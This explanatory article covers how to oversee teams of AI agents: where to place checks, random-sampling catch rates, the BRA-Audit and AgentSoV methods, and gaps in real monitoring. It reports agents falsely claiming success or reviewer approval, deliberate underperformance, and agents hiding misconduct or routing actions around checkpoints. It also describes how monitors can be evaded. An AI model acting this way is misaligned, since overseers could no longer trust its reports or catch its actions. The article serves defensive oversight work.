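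Finding the smallest vertex cover of a large network can take too much computation, but a simple rule finds one at most twice that size. The overseer picks any uncovered link, adds the agents at both ends, and repeats until every link is covered. The picked links share no agents, so any cover needs at least one separate agent for each of them, and this rule adds two.

Choosing where to place checks depends on an accurate map of the links between agents. If the nine agents in the star also share a folder, the overseer has to watch the folder as well as the hub. Checks chosen from the map won't cover links missing from it, like the one OpenAI's agents found in July 2026.

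### When the hub reports on itself

Checking the hub's mailbox covers all eight links in the star only if the messaging system supplies the copy of the messages. If the overseer instead asks a faulty hub what happened, it gets the hub's account of every link but no independent evidence about any of them.

The overseer could instead ask the leaves, which also form a vertex cover because every link in the star has a leaf at one end. That takes eight accounts rather than the one needed from the hub. To expose any single agent that lies about its messages, the overseer needs accounts from both ends of every link, so it must ask all nine agents. A mismatch between two accounts then shows that one of the two agents is wrong, but not which one.

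An overseer measuring coverage should count only checks that the checker or the surrounding software recorded, because agents sometimes make false claims about checks. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with programming agents and found that agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2 percent of them. Some agents falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work.

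### What random checks catch

Suppose an overseer checks a random share *q* of all actions and recognizes a bad one with probability *d*. The chance of catching at least one of *m* bad actions is

1 − (1 − *qd*)ᵐ.

If an overseer checks 5 percent of actions and recognizes every bad action it checks, it has a 5 percent chance of catching any single bad action. If an agent commits 14 bad actions and the overseer decides independently whether to check each one, the chance of catching at least one is about 51 percent.

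| Share checked | Bad actions the checker recognizes | Chance of a catch: 1 bad action | 14 bad actions | 59 bad actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | All | 1% | 13% | 45% |
| 5% | All | 5% | 51% | 95% |
| 5% | Half | 2.5% | 30% | 78% |
| 20% | All | 20% | 96% | Over 99.9% |

Independent sampling matters because the chance of seeing any of the 14 bad actions is still 5 percent if the overseer samples whole work sessions and all 14 happen in one session. Whole sessions give the checker more context, though, which may raise *d*.

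Random checks suit misconduct that is frequent and does little harm each time. If the overseer checks a random 5 percent of actions, an agent that keeps misbehaving will take an average of 19 bad actions before the overseer catches one. That may be acceptable if each action adds a small error to a draft, but not if each one sends confidential data outside the company.

An overseer should check rare, high-stakes actions first instead of relying on random sampling to catch them. Suppose a team takes 10,000 actions a day, 100 of them irreversible, and the overseer can check 500. Random sampling would cover about five of the irreversible actions. If the overseer checks all 100 first, 400 checks remain for the other 9,900 actions, and their coverage falls only from 5 to about 4 percent. The overseer has to check irreversible actions before they take effect, so the work has to wait for those checks.

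The software should decide which actions count as irreversible, based on what each tool can do. If agents label their own actions, a misaligned agent can label a dangerous one as routine. Some random checks are still necessary because small harms can add up and an agent might learn which actions nobody checks.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also treats reversible and irreversible threats separately. For most reversible threats, its argument resembles the sampling calculation: a misaligned model would probably need many attempts, and monitoring would probably detect at least one. It makes a separate argument about models that deliberately underperform across many tasks. Each instance looks like an ordinary mistake, so *d* may be close to zero, in which case checking more actions helps little.

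### Choosing checks while a team works

In a working team, the best place to check changes as agents build on each other's results. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *BRA-Audit*, choose new audit points before each round of work. They map the team's outputs, such as messages and tool results, and draw an arrow from each output to those that depend on it. Each output gets a weight:

weight = audit gap × reach.

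An output's audit gap is the number of rounds since the last audit of the agent that produced it. An output's reach is one plus the number of later outputs that depend on it.

An output's unchecked exposure is its own weight plus the weight of everything that feeds into it without first passing through an audit. The team's cumulative unchecked exposure is the sum of this value over all outputs. The method picks the audit point that lowers this sum the most, recalculates, and repeats until the budget runs out. In the final round, it always audits the agent that produces the final result.

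Suppose four agents, A to D, work in a chain and were all audited in the previous round. Their outputs have weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, so the cumulative exposure is 4 + 7 + 9 + 10, or 30. One audit at A lowers it to 18, at B to 16 and at C to 21, while one at D leaves it at 30. B is the best choice because a fair amount of unchecked work has built up by that point and two later outputs can still be protected. If A's last audit was three rounds ago, its weight triples and A becomes the best choice.

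The auditor reads everything between the chosen point and the previous audits, so it can find a faulty agent that is not itself an audit point. If it finds a problem, the system blocks the affected work, goes back and redoes it.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on coordination puzzles for 4 to 16 agents, 150 reasoning questions and an open-ended research task. They instructed a fifth of the agents to add false claims or corrupted results and let the method check 40 percent of the possible audit points. The table gives scores out of 100.

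| Protection | Coordination puzzles | Tokens per puzzle (thousands) | Reasoning | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No faulty agents, no protection | 81.6 | 26.7 | 92.0 | 89.7 |
| None | 44.1 | 39.5 | 39.3 | 37.7 |
| GuardAgent (safety rules turned into executable checks) | 57.4 | 42.8 | 52.0 | 58.8 |
| AuditAgent (audits each round) | 71.4 | 48.4 | 80.7 | 73.0 |
| TrinityGuard (monitors assigned in advance) | 76.3 | 55.0 | 86.0 | 80.8 |
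| BRA-Audit | 82.1 | 54.5 | 86.0 | 90.2 |
| PeerGuard (agents inspect each other) | 83.6 | 65.8 | 88.7 | 90.8 |
| Debate among agents | 86.6 | 76.1 | 93.3 | 92.5 |

BRA-Audit came close to the two strongest methods while using 17 to 41 percent fewer tokens across the three kinds of task. Tokens are the pieces of text a model processes, so they roughly measure computation. On the puzzles, BRA-Audit still used about twice as many tokens as an unprotected team without faulty agents. Some protected teams scored higher than that team, probably because the checks also caught ordinary mistakes.

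Having audits mattered much more than where they were placed. With the same 40 percent budget but randomly placed audits, teams scored 82.0 on reasoning and 82.1 on research, achieving 91 and 85 percent of BRA-Audit's improvement over no protection. BRA-Audit's advantage over random placement on reasoning was six of the 150 questions. In a separate test, ignoring the audit gap lowered the score by 6.3 points, while ignoring reach lowered it by only 2.8. An operator without a map of the team's dependencies could get much of the benefit by placing audits at random and making sure no agent goes too long without one.

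Additional audits had diminishing returns. On the reasoning questions, raising the budget from 20 to 40 percent of possible audit locations added 10 points to the score, while raising it from 40 to 100 percent added only 3.3. More audits also produced more false alarms. When no agent was faulty, the auditors wrongly flagged 5 percent of reasoning runs and 6 percent of research runs at the 40 percent budget, and 12 and 16 percent when they audited everything.

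The method doesn't account for how much harm an action could do, because reach counts only later outputs. An agent that releases finished software to customers may have a reach of one, the lowest possible, even though its action could do the most harm. An operator would have to add checks on such actions separately. The results may also not hold for an agent that misbehaves rarely and selectively, because the faulty agents had standing instructions to disrupt the work.

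### Seeing enough to trace a fault

An overseer may also want to observe the outputs that best reveal where a fault began. The overseer can choose these outputs with AgentSoV, Zhang and colleagues' method for tracing failures. It adapts a technique that manufacturers use to decide where to put sensors on a production line.

The method divides a run into stages and represents the work at stage *k* by a short list of numbers, *x*ₖ:

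*x*ₖ = *Fx*ₖ₋₁ + *Bu*ₖ + *Hz*ₖ + noise.

Here *u*ₖ is the information given to the stage and *z*ₖ is any fault that enters there. *F* describes how much of the previous stage's state carries over, and *B* and *H* describe the effects of new information and faults, respectively. Zhang and colleagues estimate the normal pattern from runs without faults, then look for departures from it. If the state is a single number and *F* = 0.5, a fault's effect halves at each stage, so an eighth is left after three. An overseer who saw only the final output could easily miss the fault.

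Two outputs can also be redundant if a fault would change both in the same way. For example, a wrong final answer may not show whether a web-browsing agent found a false fact or a programming agent misused a true one. The web agent's own output would help distinguish these cases, while another output from late in the run might add little. AgentSoV selects the set of outputs that together provide the most information about possible faults.

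In Magentic-One, the coordinator-led team, the method found the faulty step as often when it observed 10 percent of the stages as when it observed all of them, but that was only 39 percent of the time. The test included just 54 failures, so it could easily have missed a small loss of accuracy. In runs where a single agent made a chain of tool calls, observing fewer stages reduced accuracy more, so the method needed to observe more of them.

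Which agents the overseer observes matters too. In Magentic-One, hiding the web-browsing agent's outputs reduced accuracy the most. In five-agent teams, hiding the outputs of either of two agents improved accuracy, apparently because those outputs obscured signs of faults elsewhere. This is a reason to leave some records out of an analysis, but they are still worth keeping because a different method might need them.

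Failures often began in stages that did not have the most influence on the final result, so an overseer who watches only the most influential stages could miss where many failures start. The method also needs sound runs to learn from. If a misaligned agent took part in those runs unnoticed, its behavior would look normal.

### Three ways to oversee a coordinator

An operator can give an outside monitor the raw records of the coordinator's messages and tool use. This applies separation of duties, because the coordinator no longer supplies the evidence about its own work. The main drawback is that the monitor may have a lot to read if the coordinator is busy.

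The new weakness is that the monitor depends on the records and on its own ability to interpret them. Rein's *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (2026) recommends treating agents' transcripts as untrusted input and protecting the systems that record and display them as security-critical. Rein thinks current AI systems are still fairly bad at hiding misconduct from human reviewers, but that may not last. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. This would lower *d* in the sampling formula.

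An operator can instead have a second coordinator plan the same task from the original instructions, without seeing the first one's plan. This could expose a bad division of work that looks reasonable by itself. Giving the second coordinator its own workers roughly doubles the compute used. Having it only write a plan and assemble the existing workers' reports takes less compute but cannot reveal what those workers left out.

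A second coordinator may make the same mistakes as the first, and the two may disagree over harmless differences. Suppose each coordinator leaves out a safety requirement in 10 percent of tasks. If their errors are independent, both leave it out in 1 percent of tasks and they disagree in 18 percent. A correlation of 0.5 between their errors raises the first figure to 5.5 percent and lowers the second to 9 percent. Somebody has to settle each disagreement, and an agent given that job gains much of the influence the second coordinator was meant to limit. Only one coordinator should have the power to act on a plan, since otherwise either could cause harm alone.

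The third option is to narrow the coordinator's permissions. The coordinator might be allowed to assign work and assemble results, for example, but not to release software, spend money or change logs. Reid and colleagues describe approval checkpoints, placed in the software around an agent, that can limit what the agent does by itself. Narrower permissions reduce the harm a misaligned coordinator can do directly, even if nobody detects the misalignment.

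The checkpoint causes delays. If 1 in 100 of the roughly 30,000 messages an hour in OpenAI's mathematics project had needed a person's approval, and each approval took a minute, five people would have had to spend all their time on approvals. Under such pressure, they might start approving requests without reading them properly. The checkpoint also has to apply to the action, whichever agent takes it, or the coordinator could avoid it by assigning the action to a subagent. Giving the withheld permissions to a safety lead would only move the problem to another powerful agent.

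The three designs work best together. Permissions can limit irreversible harm, an outside monitor can look for repeated misconduct, and the operator can reserve a second coordinator for tasks where a bad plan would do serious damage. But all three require control over the whole team. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems in which one organization governs every agent from those in which several organizations share an environment. In a shared environment, an operator may not be able to get another company's raw records or restrict its agents.

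### How complete monitoring is in practice

Anthropic's risk report describes in unusual detail how the company monitors its own agents. It covers February to July 2026 and rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low, up from very low in the previous report.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR. Their only source was Anthropic's own internal report, so they were partly in the position of an overseer who has only the hub's account.

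Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. METR engaged them before Anthropic published an announcement on independent evaluators, and they did not have the level of access that the announcement describes. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions while Anthropic was checking it. METR expects different terms for future work.

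Anthropic has disclosed some gaps in its checks. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company's report has a section on an instance of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. Anthropic also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, an automated filter, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). That gap concerned chemical and biological risks, not misaligned agents, but it shows that a check can stay incomplete for months without anyone noticing.

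A high coverage figure means little unless the overseer also knows where the unchecked actions are. If an overseer randomly checks 95 percent of all actions, an agent that misbehaves twice goes entirely unnoticed in only 1 of 400 cases. But if the overseer checks every action on 95 percent of the computers and none on the rest, an agent working on an unmonitored computer can misbehave any number of times unseen.

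In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic says it has extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal uses of its leading models as agents, and is building controls to prevent employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. Some uses are still outside this monitoring. An operator can look for such gaps by running harmless, known test actions on every system where agents work and counting how many appear in the monitor's records.
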